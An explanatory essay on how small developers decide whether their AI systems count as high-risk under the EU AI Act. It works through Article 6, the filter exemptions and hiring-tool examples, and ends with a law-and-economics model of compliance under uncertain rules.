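# How small developers decide whether their AI systems count as high risk when the rules are ambiguous

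## What the high-risk label means and who has to apply it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risk their use poses, and its heaviest duties short of a ban apply to systems labeled "high-risk". The company that builds a system first decides whether it is high-risk, and officials may check the answer later. Large companies give this question to their legal department, but a small developer has to answer it with the people it already has. Here, "small developer" means a startup, another small or medium-sized firm, or an individual or volunteer project that builds AI systems without a compliance department.

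A hypothetical five-person startup plans to sell a hiring tool to recruiters in the EU from early 2028. The tool extracts each applicant's education, work history and skills from job applications and puts them in a searchable table. It also marks which of the advertised requirements each applicant seems to meet. It gives no score, and recruiters still open the applications themselves. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its online help for the Act, treats a tool that ranks applicants for recruiters as high-risk and exempts one that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. The founders know exactly how their software works, but they do not know which example it resembles, because it does what the exempt tool does and also marks which requirements applicants seem to meet.

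### The tiers and the two roles

The Act has four risk tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows as a pyramid. The top tier contains nine illegal practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems come next and are legal if they meet certain conditions. Makers of limited-risk systems, the third tier, mainly have to disclose that AI is being used. The bottom tier covers all other systems, whose makers have hardly any duties. The page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high risk. A founder who read only that example would reach a different answer from one who also read about the exempt CV database.

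Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a safety part of a product, or a product itself, for which the law already requires an outside safety check, as it does for many medical devices. The second is by being a stand-alone system with a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, marketing, statements and technical documents. Article 6(3), "the filter", lets the provider declare that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk because it does only a limited task. Providers cannot use the filter for systems that do profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.

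The *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in a professional capacity. So a startup that sells its own hiring tool is a provider, and a recruitment agency that buys the tool is a deployer, which has fewer duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways a deployer or reseller may take on a provider's obligations: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that bought a general-purpose chatbot and set it up to rank applicants could therefore take on these obligations without having built any software. The original vendor must normally help the new provider with documentation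 and technical access. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the AI Act in mid-2026, this duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A small firm that builds on a large vendor's product has reason to check the contract for such a clause.

### The duties behind the label

All of the duties in the table below fall on the provider. Most of them also appear in *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

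| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Find the harms the system could do to health, safety or rights, reduce them, and keep doing so while the system is in use |
| Data governance | Train and test on data that meet quality criteria, and look for bias in them |
| Technical documentation | Write a file from which an authority can judge whether the system complies |
| Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
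| Information for deployers | Supply instructions that cover the system's abilities and its limits |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can follow its working and overrule it |
| Accuracy and security | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Quality management | Run the firm's own development and checking by written procedures |
| Conformity assessment | Establish before sale that the system meets the requirements, and sign a declaration |
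| Registration | Enter the system in an EU database |

The developer of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The startup would therefore decide whether the rules apply to it and, if they do, certify that it has met them.

A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, be ready to show that document to a national authority, and register the system. The European Union shortened the registration entry in 2026 but kept the requirement because it considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. A provider whose system has no Annex III use doesn't have to write the document or register. The founders can therefore classify their system as outside the list, on the list but exempt, or high-risk, and claiming the exemption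 creates a public record.

### Who decides, and who can overrule

This first decision by the provider is a *self-assessment*. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider is responsible for it and is supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. According to the Commission's draft chapter on Annex III, the provider must assess the system's intended use before placing the system on the EU market or putting it into service, even if nobody is using it yet.

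A provider in doubt can ask the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's helpdesk, or the market surveillance authorities. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, so neither the helpdesk's answers nor the guidelines settle the law. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, another law firm's note, adds that misclassifying a high-risk system can bring penalties. A founder who decides that a system is not high-risk is therefore predicting what an official, and perhaps eventually a judge, would conclude from the same facts.

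### Ambiguity, breadth and cost

*Ambiguity* here means doubt about how a rule applies to known facts. People often run it together with two other complaints about the Act.

Ambiguity about which systems are high-risk is a separate problem from the breadth of the category and the cost of compliance. The European Commission counts as high-risk tools that score applicants' answers in online assessments, tools that run background checks on applicants, and tools that target job advertisements at particular social media users. A developer may think this list is too long and still know that its answer-scoring tool is on it. A firm can also know that its product is high-risk but be unable to pay for the documentation, testing and staff time. Better guidance wouldn't help that firm, though it might help a lot if a startup is unsure whether its hiring tool is high-risk. When small firms complain of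 "regulatory uncertainty" in a survey, they could mean any of these problems.

The problems affect each other. Doubt weighs on the startup because the duties behind the label are heavy. If the label meant only a two-page form, the founders would simply fill it in. Officials can remove doubt by widening the high-risk category, but then the duties cover more firms. The draft guidelines do some of this. The European Commission reads the conditions of the filter narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate. Yet Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* lists among the draft's most important clarifications that AI for human resources is not automatically high-risk. Both comments are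 fair. For instance, the Commission leaves software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording outside Annex III altogether, but it leaves little room to exempt tools that come close to judging an applicant.

### What a developer in doubt can do

The mildest response is for the founders to ask the Service Desk or a lawyer for advice. They would spend some time or money and would probably learn something, but they would still have to make the decision themselves.

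The founders could also play safe and assemble the full high-risk file for a tool that an authority would have accepted as exempt. This is *over-compliance*, doing more than the law requires. It is hard to detect from outside because an authority has little reason to investigate a firm for being too careful. The opposite is *under-classification*, placing a system in a lower tier than the law requires, by mistake or on purpose. The founders would do this if they registered their requirement marks as formatting and an authority later found that the marks evaluate applicants.

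*Redesign* means changing what the product does. The founders could remove the marks, which would make the product less attractive but very close to the Commission's exempt CV database. Lawmakers might be happy with that, because the software would no longer show recruiters which candidates may be worth a look.

*Regulatory arbitrage* is changing a product's design, description or location mainly to fall under lighter rules. Suppose the startup kept the marks, sold the tool as "document management", and banned recruitment use in its terms of service, while its demonstration videos showed recruiters at work. According to the European Commission, a bare exclusion in the terms does not help if the provider's overall presentation promotes the excluded use. Moving the marks into a separate module would not help either, because the Commission assesses split systems as a whole when their joint output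 materially influences a decision about a person. Redesign and arbitrage overlap, and the difference lies partly in motives that outsiders cannot see. One useful test is whether the change leaves applicants any better protected. If it alters only the paperwork, "arbitrage" is the better word.

Finally, the founders could give up part of the market. *Market exit* means withdrawing a product from a particular place or use, or never launching it there, because of the rules. The founders might sell only to recruiters outside the EU. Or they might drop recruiters and offer the same text-reading technology to job seekers who want to tailor their CVs, a use that the European Commission places outside Annex III. The second kind of exit looks like an ordinary change of business plan, so it would be easy to miss when counting products lost to regulation.

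### The state of the law in late 2026

These choices are less urgent than they would have been a year earlier, because Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The postponement also covers the Act's classification rule, so a provider of a hiring tool has no legal duty to determine the tool's risk tier before December 2027.

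Sources disagree about when lawmakers adopted the change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

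A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the startup brought its launch forward from early 2028 to the autumn of 2027, it could put off deciding whether its system is high risk. But software firms change their products all the time, so the founders would have to judge which update counts as significant.

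Ambiguity was one of the reasons for the delay. The Commission was due to publish its classification guidelines for providers by 2 February 2026, six months before the original start date, but published only a draft, on 19 May. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. The Commission extended the comment period on the draft to 23 July and, according to a vendor's blog post, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), promised a final version by the end of the year. On 24 November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, listed a draft template for the impact assessments that some deployers must carry out, but no final classification guidelines, so anyone classifying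 a system then was still working from a draft.

The technical standards, which cover how to comply once a firm knows its system is high-risk, are further behind. The law presumes that a provider who follows a published harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament records that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Early in 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gave April 2027 as the date for several of the others and reported that the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines as a stopgap. Until those texts exist, a startup that decides its system is high-risk cannot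 look up how much bias testing or human oversight will be enough, so it can only guess at what the decision will cost.

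## How the legal test works and where it leaves doubt

A provider can work through Article 6 as a series of questions. Is the software an AI system? Is it a regulated product, or a safety part of one? If not, does its intended purpose include a use on the Annex III list? Does it profile people? Does it meet one of the filter's conditions, and if so, what must the provider write down and register? Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act covers providers wherever they are established, so a startup in Toronto that sells in the EU must ask the same questions as one in Lyon.

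The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain how to interpret each step. They are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded predicts that the draft will shape how those authorities read Article 6 from 2027. A founder who departs from the draft therefore needs a good reason.

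### AI systems and regulated products

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out that much software and automated decision-making falls outside this definition. A script that checks whether an applicant left the telephone field blank follows a programmer's rule, so its developer has a good argument for stopping at the first question. A language model that identifies which lines of a CV describe education does infer, so the hiring startup has to go on to the next question.

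The product route has two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances and cars. The product must also need an outside check, which the Act calls a third-party conformity assessment.

A part is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, like software that stops a machine when conditions become unsafe. It is also one if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. This AI is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that plans heating around a family's habits is not one, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise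 the bill.

The European Union amended this part of the Act in mid-2026, conceding that the original definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to classify their systems. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as comfort, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure "would endanger" health and safety. A product that needs an outside check only for a reason such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition. The detailed duties for AI in machinery come from the machinery law instead, which the Commission must update by August 2028.

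The new wording still leaves unclear how likely the danger has to be. The amended Act refers to failures that "would" endanger people, while the European Commission writes of failures that "could", as long as the danger is more than a theoretical possibility. For example, a startup's combustion controller that is backed up by a mechanical cut-off valve that nearly always works may be a safety component under "could" but not under "would".

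A product can meet the condition about outside checks even if no outside body ever examines it, because some sector laws let the manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead. The European Union kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only for manufacturers who also apply harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Most of those standards do not exist yet. Osborne Clarke concludes that the draft captures more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed. Developers of AI in these products can't use the filter, which applies only to systems on the Annex III list.

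### A use on the list

The hiring tool is not part of a regulated product, so the founders turn to Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so a system that operates in one of these areas must also have a listed use to count as high-risk. The employment uses fall into two groups, one for recruiting or selecting people and one for managing them once they are working.

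The European Commission reads the first group broadly. In its view, recruitment starts when an employer looks for possible candidates, even before there is a formal procedure, and runs until the parties sign a contract. Evaluating candidates includes any assessment of their suitability, merit or potential, and an assessment counts if it "appreciably influences" the decision. The Commission also treats the activities named in the Act, such as filtering applications, as examples rather than a complete list.

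A tool that ranks job applicants does not move into a lower risk tier because a recruiter makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that providers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight anyway. Oversight becomes relevant only later, as evidence that the software's task is limited enough for the filter.

The provider's own description of the product matters much more. The European Commission wants the instructions, contracts, sales materials and technical documents to describe the intended use consistently. If these materials present a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A system can still count as high-risk despite a disclaimer if the sales material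 contradicts it.

Even when systems are clearly described, the European Commission's decisions about which ones fall under Annex III seem inconsistent. It leaves out a tool that monitors an employer's reputation online and one that answers new employees' questions during onboarding. Yet it includes, though as exempt, a tool that emails applicants to acknowledge their applications with the right name and pronouns. The maker of the email tool must therefore write an assessment and register, which the maker of the reputation monitor need not do. It is hard to see how a developer would have predicted this difference from the wording of Annex III.

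The rule on lending is ambiguous in a similar way. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, and the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons. A few lines later, it gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data, and says this system does not evaluate a natural person. But a sole trader's business debts are usually the trader's own debts. A startup that scores market stallholders could cite the example to argue that its system is not covered, and a consumer group could dispute this because the Commission's definition includes sole traders.

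### Profiling

If a system has a listed use, the provider should check for profiling before considering the filter, because the filter is never available to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An AI system always processes data automatically, so the provider only needs to ask whether the data are personal and whether the aim is to evaluate someone.

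According to the European Commission, evaluation always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but inferring how well they would perform a task is. Software that copies "Python, six years" from a CV into a table records what the applicant wrote, while software that rates the applicant as a strong programmer evaluates them. Many products fall between the two, such as those that guess a person's skills from job titles.

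A hiring tool can lose its exemption by profiling people other than applicants. The Commission exempts a tool that uses anonymised records to look for bias in a company's past hiring decisions. A similar tool loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, because that counts as profiling them. A developer who checks only how the software treats candidates would miss this.

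### The filter's four conditions

A system that does no profiling can leave the high-risk tier by meeting any one of four conditions. The conditions are from the law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, and the examples in the table are from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Example the Commission accepts | What the Commission rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score |
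| Improving a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the individual case |

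The pattern-detecting condition allows software to do the most. It lets a system compare a finished human decision with earlier ones and prompt a person to reconsider it, provided the person's review is meaningful and comprehensive. A preparatory task must come before an assessment, but a procedural task can also take place during it. A procedural task done beforehand may therefore meet both the procedural and preparatory conditions.

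It is less clear how the four conditions relate to risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and lists the conditions as the cases where this applies. The European Commission accepts that providers need not assess risk separately, and that an exempt system may still pose some risk. But it also wants providers to read each condition narrowly and in light of the words about material influence. A developer whose tool performs a narrow task must therefore still ask how much the result influences the decision, which is close to the separate assessment that the Commission says is unnecessary.

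One of the education examples is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. A supervisor watching an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system on the grounds that it improves a completed human activity. But the supervisor has only formed a suspicion, and analysing one student's behaviour looks a lot like profiling. A founder could reasonably infer that an AI second opinion on a recruiter's first impression is also exempt, though almost everything in the employment chapter suggests it is not.

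### Products made of several parts

When software components pass work to one another, the European Commission assesses them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents, programs that carry out linked steps toward a goal, when those steps together serve a high-risk purpose. When components are assessed together, a module that would be exempt alone loses its exemption.

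The European Commission lets a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system keep its exemption if the function does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This helps a calendar tool more than a CV parser, because a parser turns CVs into structured data for something else to use.

The Commission also states the rule on agents in two ways. It first limits the rule to agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose. In its discussion of the filter, however, it refuses the exemption to systems that are "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that limit. The difference could matter for an agent that only books interviews but shares a platform with one that ranks applicants. Its developer can argue under the narrower wording that booking is separable, but that argument may not be available under the wider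 one.

It is also unclear which company is responsible for a combined system that neither supplier planned. If a recruitment agency connects a startup's parser to another vendor's ranking engine, the combined system is high-risk, but the startup may never find out about it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities are divided along the supply chain.

### The written record and the penalty for circumvention

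The European Commission expects a provider that relies on the filter to state in its written assessment what the system is intended for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does no profiling. The provider must therefore explain why its system would be high-risk without the exemption.

The public register now holds much less information. As amended in July 2026, the list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page requires contact details for the provider and anyone acting for it, the product's name, its intended purpose, the condition claimed, and whether the product is still on the market. The earlier list in *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, also included a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the member states where it is available. Lawmakers have since deleted both items.

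The deletions save a small provider little work, because it still has to write the full reasoning for its own file. But other small developers lose a useful reference, since the summaries would have let them look up how similar firms justified their exemptions. The register will now show that a firm claimed "narrow procedural task" but not why it thought the exemption applied. Customers will see the claim too, since the Commission encourages them to check the register before they buy.

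If the assessment is wrong, the consequences depend partly on why. Under Article 80 of the Act, market surveillance authorities can re-examine a system's classification, tell the provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and demand corrective action. In section 2.7.4 of the draft, on circumvention, the European Commission says they can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A careful written assessment therefore gives some protection to a startup that made an honest mistake, but it would hurt the startup's case if it described a formatting tool while the sales videos showed shortlists. The European Union also requires member states to consider small firms' economic viability when imposing penalties.

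These checks work best on providers who use the filter, because those providers leave a record. A provider that decides its product is outside Annex III documents and registers nothing, so an authority has to find the product some other way. A developer unsure whether its product is outside the list or on the list but exempt therefore has a reason to treat it as outside, even though treating it as exempt would be more cautious.

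### Four versions of the hiring tool

Suppose first that the founders' product only converts applications into a standard format. The European Commission says that a tool that changes the format of applications, or sorts degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight, is not high-risk, but it leaves the reason unclear. It describes changing the format of data as a narrow procedural task in one place and converting application files as a preparatory task in another. It also suggests that software showing an unaltered employment history may fall outside Annex III, and it calls the exempt CV database a procedural tool while citing the provision on preparatory tasks. The reason matters because the founders have no paperwork if the converter is outside Annex III, but must register and name a condition if it is listed and exempt. In that case, the sensible course would be to claim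 both the procedural and preparatory conditions.

Conversion can also involve a hidden judgement. If the tool has to fit a Brazilian technical diploma into a European category and chooses "secondary education", a recruiter who searches for graduates will never see that applicant. The founders can't tell from the Commission's phrase "without applying evaluative weight" whether a contestable mapping like this counts as formatting or evaluation.

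In the second version, the software flags incomplete applications. In the draft's closest example, which concerns visa files, a system that detects incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant for correction "could" qualify as procedural. A hiring tool that emails applicants to ask for a missing page should be treated the same way. But if the founders show the flag to recruiters instead, the recruiters could put flagged applications aside. The Commission regards analysis that influences access to later stages as filtering in effect, so the classification could depend on who receives the flag.

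The answer also depends on what "incomplete" means, because a missing signature is only a flaw in the form, while a missing welding certificate may mean the candidate isn't qualified for a job that requires one. The Commission exempts a tool that checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official registry, returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and refers problems to staff for manual follow-up. This exemption supports the founders if their tool checks facts against a registry, but less so if a language model merely fails to find the certificate in a badly scanned CV.

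The third version, which ranks candidates, is the easiest to classify. The Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores, a "top 5" or labels such as "high fit". It remains high-risk even though recruiters can override it. Such a tool also seems to involve profiling, because it uses personal data to judge how suited people are to a job. That would make the filter unavailable, however much influence the ranking has.

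The test becomes unclear again when a search tool ranks candidates. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search. But it classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that takes recruiters' criteria, such as years of experience, finds matching profiles, including in the agency's own CV databases, and generates a shortlist. A search for "nurse, five years, Lyon" over a CV database also returns a list of matching people. That list could be a search result or a shortlist, and the answer may depend on the order of the names or on whether the software recognises that "ward sister" means a nurse. The founders will want to improve their search, and each improvement makes the exempt product more like the high-risk one.

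The fourth version is a general office assistant that drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about files, and that some recruiters use to compare candidates. If the startup advertises it as "one assistant for every task" and excludes nothing, the European Commission would probably treat recruitment as part of its intended purpose, which would make it high-risk. If every document rules out assessing job applicants and nothing in the marketing contradicts that, the assistant is not high-risk, and a customer who turns it into a tool for ranking applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties.

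Most real companies would fall between those positions. The terms of service might exclude hiring decisions while the website advertises the product as "for teams in finance, sales and HR". HR departments also do a lot of work unrelated to choosing candidates, so the phrase doesn't clearly promote the excluded use. The Commission asks for limits that are clear, concrete and coherent, but gives no example of an adequate one. It also does not explain what the founders should do if usage data or support tickets show that recruiters ignore the exclusion.

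The Commission's position also has a legal weakness. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its materials, and it excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from that purpose. But when the materials don't mention a use, the Commission uses foreseeability to help decide whether that use is part of the purpose. A provider could argue in court that a use it never mentioned is at most foreseeable misuse. The Commission could reply that a provider who advertises software for every use has mentioned this one. The reply has some force, because a rule that rewarded vagueness would be a poor one, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

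The full product, which the founders want to sell, organises applications and marks the requirements that each applicant seems to meet. The draft is less favourable to it than the example of the exempt CV database suggests. The European Commission lists "assessing compatibility of a candidate's profile or experience with the selection criteria" among the high-risk functions, and a mark beside "experience leading a team" is such an assessment. The founders' best counterargument is that the accreditation checker also gives a yes-or-no answer about a requirement. That comparison might support exempting a mark for "holds a driving licence" if the software checks an official source. It would not support exempting marks that rest on the software's interpretation of someone's career, so a cautious adviser would tell the founders to remove those marks or treat the full product as high-risk.

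### Why more examples would not settle the terms

Much of the remaining doubt comes from three expressions: "materially influence", "preparatory" and "safety component". The Commission has tried to clarify them mainly by adding examples. Some of these are inconsistent, which better editing of the final version could fix. The larger difficulty is that each expression refers to something outside the software.

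Whether a tool materially influences hiring depends on how recruiters use it. The startup sells the same code to a recruiter with twelve applications and a recruiter with three thousand. The first will probably read them all and may barely notice the requirement marks, while the second may open only the applications with every mark. The European Commission considers actual use in its example of background checks, where human review is formally part of the process but the software's output "heavily influences" who advances. But the provider has to classify its product before the first sale, when no recruiter has used it yet.

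The Commission adds to the problem by using terms that do not seem to set the same threshold. Following the Act's preamble, it explains that a system without material influence has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. Elsewhere it asks whether a system "appreciably influences" the process, "meaningfully conditions" access to jobs, or plays a "decisive role". A mark that leads a recruiter to open one application before another may have an appreciable influence without being decisive.

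The word "preparatory" raises the same difficulty about timing. The Commission treats as decisive the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision, but customers arrange their own processes. One agency may use the founders' table as a filing system and start assessing candidates a week later. At another, a manager may scan the table and choose five people to interview that afternoon, so building the table is nearly the same act as assessing the candidates.

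A developer applying the "safety component" test may not know how the surrounding product will be designed. The startup that makes the combustion controller may not know whether an appliance manufacturer will fit the cut-off valve, or whether a later model will leave it out. Even if an example covers appliances with and without the valve, the startup still can't learn from it which kind will use its software.

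The examples still settle cases that closely resemble them. The draft should leave no doubt about how to classify a tool that scores interview answers or one that only schedules interviews. But new products tend to combine features of exempt and high-risk examples. The Commission's job-description generator shows how a small change can alter the classification. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the software writes them up, the tool is exempt. If the software also works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who can get the job. It is unclear which classification applies if the software suggests one extra qualification and the recruiter accepts it without much thought. The European Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and expects to update them, so it may eventually address this case, but developers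 will have come up with other unclear cases by then.

### The dispute over the filter

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no such filter, so any system with a use on the Annex III list was high-risk. Lawmakers added exemptions during the negotiations. In 2023, the European Parliament's legal service and several civil society groups objected that the filter gave developers too much discretion.

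The developer decides whether its own product qualifies for the exemption, has money at stake, and knows more about the product than any official. Two firms with nearly identical tools could reach opposite conclusions in good faith, and a less scrupulous firm would save money by claiming the exemption. The people who bear the risk, such as job applicants, take no part in the decision and may not know about it.

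The final law restrains developers by denying the exemption to systems that profile people, requiring providers to keep a written assessment, and letting authorities overrule it. The 2026 amendment weakened one of these restraints by removing the summary of reasons from the public register. A group representing applicants can still find out that a vendor claimed the exemption, but it would have to persuade an authority to look at the reasoning. The European Union maintains that the shorter entry strikes a better balance without undermining protection. That is plausible for market surveillance, since officials can request the full document, but much less convincing for public accountability, which lawmakers gave as the other purpose of registration.

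Firms now complain of the opposite problem, that the Commission interprets the filter too narrowly in its draft. Osborne Clarke's warning, mentioned in the previous section, is similar. The complaint has some legal basis, because Article 6(3) lists four conditions, any one of which is sufficient. A firm can argue that once its tool performs a narrow procedural task, the law presumes that the tool does not materially influence decisions. On that view, the Commission's interpretation reopens a question that lawmakers had already settled.

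The Commission argues that exceptions to fundamental-rights rules should be read narrowly. It can also point to the opening words of Article 6(3), which exempt systems because they pose no significant risk. It would be odd to exempt a "procedural" tool for having a narrow task if, in practice, it determined which applicants a recruiter saw. This second argument seems the stronger one for tools that affect individual outcomes. It is weaker for the email and scheduling tools, where nobody sees much risk but the provider still has to document and register.

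The narrow reading makes more cases predictable for a small developer, an advantage the complaint overlooks. A founder who knows that any score, ranking or label of usefulness means a system fails the procedural condition can decide quickly, even if the result is expensive. A generous reading would exempt more products, but it would require finer judgements about how much influence is too much, which a five-person firm would struggle to make.

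The filter is difficult to change. According to the European Commission's page for Article 6, the Commission may add or loosen a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, and no change may lower the overall level of protection. Firms that want a wider filter would therefore have to show that particular kinds of system pose no significant risk, and most of that evidence would come from products already in use.

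## What theory predicts when a rule is uncertain

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how firms respond to vague rules, mostly those on accidents, pollution and competition. In their standard model, a firm weighs the cost of taking more care against the chance of a penalty. The model predicts that uncertainty can lead the same firm to do either more or less than the law requires, depending on how uncertain the rule is.

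### How doubt changes the amount of care

The model is the work of Richard Craswell and John Calfee. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, wrote for lawyers, and Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, wrote for economists. In a simple version, a firm chooses its level of care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

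c(x) + P(x)D

In this model, a firm chooses a level of care x, which costs c(x). P(x) is the chance that an authority finds the firm in breach, and D is the penalty. More care costs more but lowers P. The firm adds care until the next unit costs as much as the expected penalty it removes, which is where c′(x) = −P′(x)D. With a fixed penalty, the incentive to take care depends on how steeply P falls as care rises, so a firm that faces a 60% chance of a fine whatever it does has no financial reason to take any care.

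Suppose the founders of the hiring startup accept that their tool is high-risk, but no published standard specifies how many hours of bias testing an authority will require. The figures here are invented. Testing for x hours costs 2x² euros, because each extra hour takes staff away from more valuable work than the last. The authority always checks, and the penalty for too little testing is €60,000. In each row of the table, the required number of hours is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range.

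| Hours the authority may require | Cheapest choice | Cost of testing | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 hours | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| 90 to 110 | 110 hours | €24,200 | €0 | €24,200 |
| 50 to 150 | 150 hours | €45,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| 0 to 200 | 75 hours | €11,250 | €37,500 | €48,750 |

When the requirement lies between 90 and 110 hours of testing, the founders test for 110 hours, which removes all the risk for €4,200 more than they would spend under a clear rule. With a range of 50 to 150, each extra hour reduces the expected penalty by €600, which is enough to justify testing for the full 150 hours. With a range of 0 to 200, each hour reduces it by only €300, and any hour after the 75th costs more than that. The founders therefore stop at 75 hours, below the average requirement of 100, and accept a 62.5% chance of the penalty.

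Wide uncertainty about a rule does more damage when enforcement is weak. If the authority checks only half of all firms, the founders still test for 100 hours under the clear rule and 110 under the slightly vague one. But when the requirement could be anywhere from 50 to 150 hours, it is now cheapest for them to do no testing and accept an expected penalty of €30,000. An authority with few inspectors can therefore get good results from a clear rule but very poor ones from a vague rule with the same average requirement.

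In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) let the penalty depend on the harm. They use x for the amount of risk a firm imposes on others, L for the resulting harm and F for the chance of liability. At the socially best level of risk, x*, a firm has a reason to over-comply if F′(x*)L(x*) is greater than [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*). The left side is what the firm gains by lowering its chance of having to pay. The right side is the harm it expects not to pay for, which gives it a reason to take more risk.

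The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on the penalty for a slight breach. If a firm just over the legal limit must pay for all the harm it causes, its liability jumps at the limit, and it may stay well within it. If the firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allows, there is no jump, and Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can then lead only to under-compliance. They also show that legal errors do not cancel out, even when an authority is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Risk aversion strengthens the incentive to over-comply.

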